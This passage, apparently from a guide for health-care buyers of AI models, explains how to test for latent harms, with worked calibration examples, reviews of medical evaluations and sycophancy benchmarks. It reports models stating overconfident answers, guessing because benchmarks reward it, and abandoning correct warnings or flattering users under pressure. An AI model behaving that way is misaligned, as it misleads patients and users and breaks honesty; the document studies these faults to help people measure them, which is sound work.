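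The fall in environmental reporting is large. Developers evidently knew how to produce the figures in 2022, so lack of a method can't explain why so few produced them in 2025. The evidence on bias is weaker. The 11 models released between July and September 2025 averaged 1.09, the best quarterly average since early 2023, but one good quarter can't show whether the decline has ended.

Yearly averages can also fall because companies that report less enter the market, so Reuel and colleagues compared successive releases from the same companies. They found that Meta had reported on bias in detail for its OPT models and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release. Trends at Google and Anthropic were similar.

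Developers and outsiders, taken together, reported on sensitive content more consistently than on any other subject. It includes hate speech and culturally offensive images, which are among the faults users are most likely to notice and share. Privacy, which users can hardly judge from a conversation, averaged 0.24 in developers' reports in 2025. This fits the suspicion that visible harms get more attention, but seven subjects are too few to establish it. Bias, which is often visible only in comparisons, scored higher than privacy, and some subjects are harder to measure than others.

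The survey's average scores are a poor basis for choosing a supplier because they combine old and new models and all seven subjects. In its sample, Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic scored 1.22 on bias and 1.33 on sensitive content, but zeros for environmental costs and moderation labour lowered its average. A hospital could not use any of these scores to decide which supplier's model flatters patients least.

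### What health-care researchers have measured

Coverage is also uneven in medicine, where researchers have published thousands of evaluations and mistakes can be grave. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* is a systematic review of 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 (by coincidence, the 75 system cards also contained 519 evaluations). Of the studies reviewed, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% measured fairness, bias or toxicity, and 1.2%, or about six studies, measured calibration and uncertainty.

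The review probably missed some calibration measurements, because the reviewers worked mainly from titles and abstracts and read the methods sections only when they disagreed. They could easily have overlooked a result in an appendix. But even if they missed four out of five studies that measured calibration, the true share would be only 6%. Researchers were measuring how often the models were right, but very seldom tested whether a doctor or patient could tell when they were wrong.

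Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care, and 44.5% assessed medical knowledge, for instance with questions from licensing exams. A later review by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) covers 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048, or 23%, used real patient data, which suggests considerable progress, though the two reviews may have defined such data differently. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials, which randomly assign people to use a system or not and then track what happens. Of the rest, 1,857 studies used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks, which cannot detect emotional reliance or slow changes in behaviour.

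Estimates of how many studies assess bias depend heavily on who does the counting and how. In *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026) searched for work up to June 2025. They found 278 studies that explicitly assessed bias and 757 otherwise eligible studies that did not, which means 27% assessed it. They give much lower rates for individual specialties, with 11.7% in psychiatry, 9.8% in oncology and 6.5% in radiology. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) place 37.7% of 247 studies under "fairness and inclusiveness". This figure may overstate how many studies tested for bias, because the keywords for the category include "concise", "comprehensive" and "acceptability". A study that rated how concise a chatbot's answers were could therefore count as a study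 of fairness.

These percentages (15.8%, 27% and 37.7%) therefore cannot show a trend. The review by Matsuoka and colleagues is more informative about the categories with few or no studies. Two of its 247 studies measured privacy protection and none measured security. The review had no category for calibration, so it cannot show whether calibration was getting more attention than in the earlier review.

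Papers discuss risks much more often than they test for them. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* covers 40 studies of models that read children's medical records. Thirty discussed privacy or ethics, but only one compared fairness across groups of patients. A search for the word "bias" would have returned many papers that had no results on it.

A harm may be adequately tested even if only a small share of studies measure it. Six sound studies of calibration might be enough for the manager's purpose if they tested current models, but 400 studies of retired models would not be. Some of the 757 studies without a bias assessment may have covered tasks where patients' backgrounds hardly mattered. The surveys are best used to judge how hard a result will be to find, and the manager still has to look for tests of the particular harm, model and use.

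### Recording what is missing

The search should end in a written record, with one line for each marked harm. "Tested" and "not tested" are too coarse as entries. A more useful set would be:

- a sound result for this version, used in a similar way
- a result for an older version or a different use
- a statement that somebody tested, without figures
- a usable test, but no published result
- no usable test

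For flattery, the manager might write that usable tests exist, that the developer has published a comparison for its general chatbot, and that nobody has published results for the assistant with the supplier's instructions. This is specific enough for the manager to ask the supplier for any unpublished results. If there are none, the hospital knows which test to commission. Where no usable test exists, the manager may instead limit how the assistant is used, for example by having it refer every question about stopping a medicine to a pharmacist.

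The record also needs a date and the exact version of the model, because an update can make every entry outdated. It needs new lines when people use the assistant in a new way. For example, if nurses start using it to draft letters to family doctors, the harms and the people affected change.

Ten latent harms recur across many products. Their scores are averages for developers' release reports from January to September 2025, calculated from quarterly figures by Reuel and colleagues, who use a scale from 0 to 3.

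| Harm | Why ordinary use hides it | Does a usable test exist? | How often is it reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident answers | Users cannot check them, and the pattern appears only over many answers | Yes | In 1.2% of 519 health-care studies up to early 2024; not among Reuel and colleagues' subjects |
| Sycophancy | Users like it and see only their own side | Yes | In OpenAI's card for GPT-5; none of the surveys counts it separately |
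| Emotional reliance | It grows slowly and can feel good | Partly; the full effect requires studies of users over time | Harms to autonomy had very few tests up to 2023, as Rauh and colleagues found |
| Different treatment of similar people | Each response looks fine on its own | Yes, though many tests cover only gender and occupation | Score of 0.57 for bias; in 27% of the medical studies that Gupta and colleagues counted |
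| Less accurate answers for some groups | Users see only their own answers | Yes | Score of 0.68; in one of 40 studies of children's records |
| Poorer generated speech in some accents or dialects | Listeners hear few other voices for comparison | Rauh and colleagues found none up to 2023 | Only four evaluations of audio of any kind up to 2023 |
| Disclosure of personal data from training | The person concerned is not in the conversation | Partly; reliable methods are scarce | Score of 0.24; privacy in two of the 247 studies that Matsuoka and colleagues reviewed |
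| Dangerous replies to rare wordings | Few users ever meet the conditions | Partly; testers must try very many prompts or search for the trigger | None of the surveys counts it separately |
| Energy use and carbon emissions | The cost falls elsewhere | Yes, with data from the developer | Score of 0.23, down from 1.71 in 2022 |
| Poor conditions for data workers and moderators | The work happens out of users' sight | Hardly; outsiders depend on disclosure | In 8% of the 186 release reports |

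## Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Overconfidence is one of the easier latent harms to measure. The standard measures need a level of confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks, the shared question sets developers use to compare models, already supply both. Yet when they reviewed nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found dozens of other scores and no calibration results. They may have missed an isolated case, but a buyer should expect to run this test or pay for it, especially in health care, where researchers have rarely measured calibration.

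### Running the test

The tester first collects questions that resemble those in real use and have known answers. For the hospital's assistant, pharmacists could take real questions from discharged patients and agree on the answer to each. Some should be questions that nobody could answer from what the patient wrote, because an assistant that sounds sure of those is overconfident by definition. New or private questions are safer than published ones, which may be in the model's training data. The number of questions needed depends on how small a gap between confidence and accuracy the tester wants to detect.

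The next step is to obtain a confidence for each answer, and there are four common ways to do it.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, so four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Length alone therefore lowers the score, and testers often correct for this by taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer, which brings the example back to 0.9. Many commercial developers don't give outsiders access to token probabilities.

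A stated percentage is simpler to get, since the tester just asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any model, but the percentage can change depending on how the question is worded.

Testers can measure confidence without such a request by checking how often repeated samples agree. They ask the same question ten times, and if seven answers agree, they record the confidence as 70%. This takes ten times as many queries, and someone has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

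Users normally see a model's confidence expressed in hedging words, such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". The tester has to turn these into numbers, for instance by asking readers how likely an answer containing each phrase seems to be correct.

The four kinds of confidence can differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse. A result is therefore hard to interpret unless testers report which kind they measured. For a product that talks to patients, the wording of the answers matters most.

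The tester then marks each answer right or wrong, groups the answers by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers 1,000 questions and gives one of three levels of confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 75% | 15 points |
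| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | none |
| All answers (average 80%) | 1,000 | 695 | 69.5% | 10.5 points |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 50% lies on the diagonal, but the points for 70% and 90% fall below it, which indicates overconfidence.

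Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction and weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

For the assistant this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.105.

The Brier score needs no groups. For each answer, the tester takes the confidence p and a result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then averages the squared differences:

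Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot. The three groups add 126, 69 and 25, for a total of 220. Dividing by the 1,000 answers gives a score of 0.22.

Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault. A second assistant could get the same 695 answers right but state confidence of 75%, 65% and 50% for the three groups. Its accuracy would also be 69.5%, but its calibration error would be zero. If the hospital sent answers with 90% confidence straight to patients and had a pharmacist check the rest, it would expect 60 mistakes among the first assistant's 600 unchecked answers but get 150. The second assistant never states 90% confidence, so the pharmacist would check all its answers, which is more work but the right decision for an assistant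 this unreliable.

Good calibration isn't enough either. Imagine a third assistant that also gets 695 answers right and states 69.5% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help a patient tell a good answer from a bad one or help a pharmacist choose which answers to check.

To catch this, testers need to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

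| Assistant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90%, 70% or 50% | 69.5% | 0.105 | 0.220 | 0.59 |
| States 75%, 65% or 50% | 69.5% | 0 | 0.206 | 0.59 |
| Always states 69.5% | 69.5% | 0 | 0.212 | 0.50 |

No single column is enough to choose among the three assistants. The first two have the same AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidence levels. The second has the best Brier score, but the useless third one also scores better than the first, whose overconfidence worsens its score more than its weak separation of right from wrong answers improves it.

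The first assistant's developer can easily repair it by replacing every 90% with 75% and every 70% with 65%, which turns it into the second assistant. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists this method, called histogram binning, alongside others that adjust all of a model's probabilities with a simple formula. The developer should then test the new figures on fresh questions, since a correction that works on one set may not work on another.

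### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a percentage with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

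ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy. They report that five models did worse than a random guesser who honestly states 25%, who would score 0.1875. The second assistant in the example above would also fail that comparison, with 0.206, despite perfect calibration. A score over 0.25 is much stronger evidence, because a perfectly calibrated model would not exceed that whatever its accuracy. Flash-Lite's score is well above it. Claude Opus 4.6 erred in the opposite direction and was underconfident on all four types of question.

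*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a plainer example of overconfidence in GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper audited models answering questions as agents, meaning that they carry out tasks with some independence. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence, averaging 98.5%. About two of those answers should have been wrong, but 21 were. Such errors add up when an agent relies on several answers in a row. If the errors are independent, three answers should all be right 96% of the time at 98.5% accuracy, but only 57% of the time at the measured accuracy of 82.9%.

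Two models can also have the same average calibration error but be miscalibrated at different levels of confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had a calibration error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, which the study treats as respectable. At the highest level of confidence, though, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Someone who acted only on the most confident answers could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's stated confidence much more than on Gemini 3.1's.

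The three studies show that miscalibration persists in some leading models of 2026, and that it varies enough for a buyer to need a result for the particular model and use. Because the studies used different tasks, their figures can't be used to compare calibration between generations of models.

### Whether post-training makes calibration worse

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then turn this base model into an assistant through post-training, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the report's chart for multiple-choice questions, which shows that the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was noticeably worse.

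A base model's confidence is likely to match its accuracy well, because pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove such errors. Post-training often rewards other things, such as answers people like.

Later experiments suggest the damage depends on the training method. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on choices between pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), was significantly miscalibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that calibration was worst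 with DPO, and improved it with a further round of training aimed at calibration.

Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the post-trained versions of Qwen3 had lower calibration error than the base versions and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This held across model sizes and for all three confidence measures the study compared. The GPT-4 result is therefore best read as a reason to test calibration again after post-training.

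The effect of longer reasoning on calibration is just as unclear. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that reasoning step by step can spoil calibration. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at its standard setting (0.117) and high setting (0.121) than with little reasoning (0.141). But reasoning tends to produce more right answers, which improves a Brier score even if calibration stays the same, so the two findings may not conflict.

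Developers can sometimes use a base model to correct a post-trained model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusted GPT-4o's confidence by comparing it with that of a small base model, Gemma-3-12B, which cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method doesn't require questions with known answers, so it is useful where expert labelling is expensive.

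### Why models guess when they could abstain

An unsure model can also abstain by replying "I don't know" or asking for more information. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models guess too often because the usual benchmarks reward guessing.

The argument starts with pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, and a model can learn them only from its training data. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the data is a good estimate of the share that never appear. So if 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in its training data is true.

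Post-training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but benchmark scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may reject a version that abstains instead of guessing.

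Their remedy is to print a confidence target, t, in each question and to deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

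Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. To reduce errors, they used a simple method in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The figures below are derived from their published scores, and the remaining answers were abstentions.

| Model | Right, ordinary use | Wrong, ordinary use | Right, with the method | Wrong, with the method |
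|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The method cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds and its right answers by only a seventh. It would still have lowered all four models' scores on a leaderboard that counts right answers. When the models were told they would lose a point for each error, the method improved all four scores. It also helped slightly when they were told there was no penalty, but that result is less informative because the researchers had changed the method to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

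The experiment also measured overconfidence without asking for a percentage. When wrong answers carried a stated penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. A tester can test any model this way by raising the stated penalty in steps and checking whether the model abstains more and whether its remaining answers are accurate enough to justify the risk.

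Other researchers accept much of this argument but doubt that it explains everything. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, lack of knowledge and the incentive to guess, but run no experiment to separate them. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest replies differ, so a difference in its behaviour would point to the incentive to guess.

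*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward overconfidence as well as flattery. If so, assistants could still be overconfident even if developers corrected every benchmark.

Developers can resist this incentive and accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini. On the same factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered nearly everything, but more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

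*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for abstaining during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is direct evidence that incentives shape guessing, but the study changed the training reward itself and did not test whether new leaderboards would change what developers do.

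Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that benchmarks keep their present scores and add a column for calibration. That would be easier to adopt, since old and new results would stay comparable, but developers might ignore the new column. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal is also limited, because real users seldom say how sure they want a model to be. A model that abstains sensibly when a question states the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when a patient just asks about a tablet.

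### Outside tests of the Epic sepsis model

Poor confidence scores can go unnoticed in a product in use, even when the users are professionals. Epic, an American supplier of electronic medical records, built a model into its software that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The scores are meant to help staff treat sepsis early, which saves lives. The model is not a language model, but staff must still judge how far to trust its scores.

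The best-known outside validation appeared in 2021, when hospitals were already using the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of this first version found AUROC values from 0.47 to 0.83. At 0.83, a patient who developed sepsis would get a higher score than one who didn't about five times in six, while at 0.47 the model did slightly worse than chance. Ward staff could hardly have discovered this themselves, because they saw one alert at a time and had no list of the patients the model had missed.

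Epic then released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROC values from 0.82 to 0.92. The improvement looks large, but the studies of the two versions used different hospitals and methods, so an exact comparison is impossible. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and the study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

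It also found that many alerts were false, which can happen even when a model ranks patients well. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 16 of them along with 10% of the others. Only 14% of its 114 alerts will be correct. A nurse who takes an alert to mean that sepsis is likely will usually be wrong, or will learn to ignore the alerts. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the ranking. The hospital has to compare the risk that an alert implies with how often flagged patients develop sepsis, as in a calibration test.

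External validation is still far from routine. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies reported any.

### How a calibration test can mislead

Calibration error depends on how the tester groups the answers. Groups that are too wide let opposite errors cancel out. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 500 at 60%, of which 70% are right. If the tester groups the answers by confidence level, the calibration error is 0.10. If the tester puts all the answers in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the calibration error is zero.

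Groups that are too small create errors by chance. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 90% would have an average error of about 0.07 in groups of ten answers, and less than 0.01 in groups of a thousand. Testers sometimes report the largest error in any group, which is even more sensitive to chance. The proof study found a largest error of 0.75 for Gemini 3.1, but a few answers can produce an error that large. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, one group for GPT-5.6 Sol has the same error and contains just two answers, both wrong. A good report therefore gives the number of answers in each group, results for more than one grouping, and the Brier score, which doesn't depend on groups.

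Unrepresentative questions are a more serious problem because no calculation can correct for them. Half of the ConfidenceBench questions require exact words from books or facts that the model could not know. These are a fair way to provoke overconfidence, but patients rarely ask them. In the same study, Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial questions and slightly underconfident on unknowable ones, so a different mix would have changed its overall result. The hospital should measure calibration separately for each kind of question that matters, such as doses, side effects and when to seek help, and for patients who write in poor English.

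Multiple-choice questions also make marking easier than it is in practice. A reply to a patient may contain six claims, five of them right. The tester can mark the whole reply wrong or mark each claim separately, and the two methods will give different results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard how to define confidence and correctness for free-form answers as an open research problem. Until there is an agreed method, it makes sense to mark the claims a patient would act on, and to state the marking rule before seeing the results.

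Stated confidence can also depend on how the request is worded. ConfidenceBench asked for a number from 0 to 100, with 25 representing a random guess among four options. Models often gave exactly 25% on unknowable questions, even though some guessed right much more often. If the request suggested that number, the models may have been following the instructions more than estimating their chances.

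Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by a user. A tester who pastes answers into a new conversation to ask about confidence may therefore get lower figures than one who asks in the original conversation. It is best to repeat the test with several wordings, including one that never mentions confidence. If the hospital's assistant will not show patients a percentage, the test that never mentions confidence, scored on the hedging words in the answers, is the closest to what patients will experience.

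## Measuring whether a model tells users what they want to hear

A user's reply can change a model's answer as well as its confidence. Suppose the hospital's assistant correctly tells a patient not to take ibuprofen with his blood thinner. He replies that he has always thought it was fine, and the assistant agrees with him even though he has given no evidence. A calibration test that stops after the first answer would miss this, so the tester has to send the patient's reply too.

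Sycophancy covers at least four behaviours, and each needs its own test.

| Behaviour | Example from the hospital | What the tester does | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a right answer under pressure | The assistant withdraws a correct warning when the patient objects | Suggests a wrong answer after a right one | A neutral "are you sure?" |
| Echoing opinions | It calls a fasting diet sensible because the patient likes the idea | States an opinion along with the question | The same question with no opinion, or the opposite one |
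| Inflating praise | It calls a poor exercise plan excellent | Submits the plan as the user's own work | The same plan, presented as a stranger's |
| Affirming conduct or self-image | It tells a patient who shouted at a nurse that he did nothing wrong | Describes what the user did | Replies written by people, or the nurse's account |

Sharma, Tong and colleagues built an early set of such tests, SycophancyEval, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Its four tasks tested whether an assistant would match its feedback on a text to the user's stated opinion of it, drop a right answer when challenged, shift its answers towards a belief the user mentioned, or repeat a user's mistake. All five assistants they tested showed sycophancy across the four tasks. Developers have since replaced those assistants, but researchers still use the tests. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), for instance,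 extended the same four kinds of prompt to longer conversations.

### Changing a right answer under pressure

This behaviour is the easiest to measure because the tester knows the right answer. Suppose the assistant answers 500 of the pharmacists' questions and gets 400 right. After each right answer the tester suggests a wrong one, such as "I think it's safe to take both", and the assistant changes its answer in 80 of the 400 cases, or 20%.

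Some of those 80 changes may have nothing to do with the patient's opinion. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and any question about an answer can read as a hint that it was wrong. To measure these effects, the tester replies to the same 400 original answers with only "Are you sure?" This time 20 answers change, or 5%, compared with 20% before. The difference of 15 percentage points is due to the patient's opinion. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so the true effect is probably between 10 and 20 points.

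Leaving out the neutral challenge can badly distort the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed 46% of their answers on average when asked only "are you sure?"

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues audited SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that challenges models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. SycEval had found that models yielded more often when the user's objection came before the answer than when it came after. But in the two mildest of its four levels of objection, only the early version named an answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, models yielded less often to the early objection in three of five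 comparisons. The audit used small open models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a commercial assistant, but the flaw was in the prompts and could affect a test of any model.

The worked example has a milder form of the same problem. Unlike "Are you sure?", the reply "I think it's safe to take both" mentions a wrong answer and says that the user believes it. A tester can separate these two effects by adding a third reply that mentions the wrong answer without endorsing it, such as "Another possible answer is that both are safe. Are you sure?" If 50 answers (12.5%) flip after that reply, half of the 15-point difference comes from the mention and half from the user's belief.

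Gupta, Jindal and colleagues found two other ways a test can mislead. Testers often tell the model to reply in a fixed format so that software can mark the answer. Moving that instruction from the objection to the original question made one model yield 19 points more often and another 8 points less. Trying each question only once can also give a false result, because a model that yields in 20% of attempts will appear never to yield if the tester records only its most likely reply. The researchers therefore sampled 20 replies to each prompt.

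### Yielding or justified revision

A model that never changed its mind would do perfectly on the test so far, and it would be a bad assistant. Patients are sometimes right. The tester therefore needs the opposite control, a correct suggestion after a wrong answer. The hospital's assistant got 100 questions wrong, which supplies the cases. Here are three possible results:

| Assistant | Gives up a right answer for a wrong suggestion | Gives up a wrong answer for a right suggestion | Difference |
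|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the suggestion | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Yields whatever the suggestion | 20% | 20% | none |
| Hardly ever changes its answer | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

The first two look identical on the original test. The third would get the top rank on that test, but it wouldn't correct a real mistake that a patient pointed out.

The 70% acceptance rate in the control could reflect uncertainty more than good judgement, because models tend to be unsure about the questions they get wrong, and an unsure model will accept almost any suggestion. To check, the tester can respond to some of the model's wrong answers by suggesting a different wrong answer. If the assistant accepts right suggestions 70% of the time and new wrong ones 65% of the time, it is hardly telling them apart.

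SycEval calls a model's change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy, and a change from wrong to right progressive sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy through the stages of training, counts only the regressive kind. The regressive figure is the better measure of harm, but a buyer also needs the progressive figure to tell whether a model with a low regressive score has good judgement or just rarely changes its answers.

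### Echoed opinions and inflated praise

When a question has no agreed answer, the simplest test is to state an opinion and count how often the model agrees. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) did this with 4,950 prompts on 33 topics, using wordings such as "Don't you agree?". It scored full agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0. A raw agreement rate can overstate flattery, because the model might have given the same answer if the user had stated no opinion. For example, a model would probably say that bullying is wrong whether or not the user said so first.

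Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, first established what each model says before the user states a preference. They asked 17 models 30 times whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, and kept a choice only if a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user then stated a preference opposite to the model's verdict, without arguing for it, and asked again.

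The models reversed their verdicts in anywhere from 5.3% of replies (Gemini 3 Flash) to 55.7% (Mistral 7B). All eight GPT and Gemini models had rates of 17.5% or lower, but only two of the nine open models did. More capable models generally reversed less often. However, nearly all the GPT and Gemini models were smaller, cheaper versions, and the test included no Claude model, so the results provide little evidence about the largest models on sale.

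Models also reversed more often in replies about education (39%) and relationships (32%) than in those about health (13%) and the environment (7%). Jiang and colleagues treat every reversal as sycophantic because the user gives no new relevant information. That seems too strict for some topics. If someone asks whether evening classes are a good idea, her wish to attend them is a reason in their favour, whereas a wish to litter has no bearing on whether littering is bad. Some reversals on personal matters may therefore be sensible, though a complete change from "bad" to "good" is hard to defend when the model had been so consistent.

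The study also tested whether anyone could detect a reversal from the reply alone. The best detector, a small language model trained on labelled examples, had an average AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Two general-purpose models without this training scored 0.59 and 0.54, and almost every detector failed on replies from GPT-5.6 Luna. A detector trained on replies from all nine open models did better on the GPT models, scoring 0.79. The task was harder than real life in one respect, because the researchers had forbidden the models to mention the user's preference, which removed giveaways such as "Your preference is valid". Even so, the low scores help to explain why users miss this behaviour.

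To test for inflated praise, the tester submits the same piece of work several times, as the user's own, as a stranger's, and with a remark such as "I'm really proud of this", then compares the assessments. Work with a known flaw gives a clearer result than work of uncertain quality. For example, if an exercise plan has a patient running a week after a hip operation, the tester can count how many replies mention the danger. A reply that mentions it passes, even if its tone is kind.

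### Approval of a user's conduct

When users describe a quarrel to a model, they rarely state a belief that a tester can mark as true or false. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for these conversations. It is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding anything that challenges it.

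The benchmark measures four ways a model can tell users what they want to hear. Validation means endorsing the user's feelings or perspective. Indirectness means giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance. Framing means accepting a doubtful assumption in the user's question. Moral sycophancy means siding with the user in a conflict, whichever side they are on.

For the first three, an AI judge gives each reply a 1 if it shows the behaviour and a 0 if not, and does the same for a human reply to the same prompt. The score is the average difference:

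score = (1 ÷ number of prompts) × Σ (model's 1 or 0 − human's 1 or 0)

Zero means that the model does it as often as people do. These are the underlying averages for 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice:

| Behaviour | Models | People | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 0.50 |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 0.63 |
| Accepting the framing | 88% | 60% | 0.28 |

The gaps were about as large on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had decided that the writer was at fault in all 2,000 posts. Models also did not challenge the assumption in 86% of 3,777 statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

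Such comparisons depend on whose replies represent people. Cheng, Yu and colleagues used highly rated Reddit comments for the forum posts, and Reddit users can be blunter than a friend or a nurse. In the related experiments, Cheng and colleagues took the human replies from top-voted comments and professional columnists, and say these probably reflect American norms. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questions these baselines.

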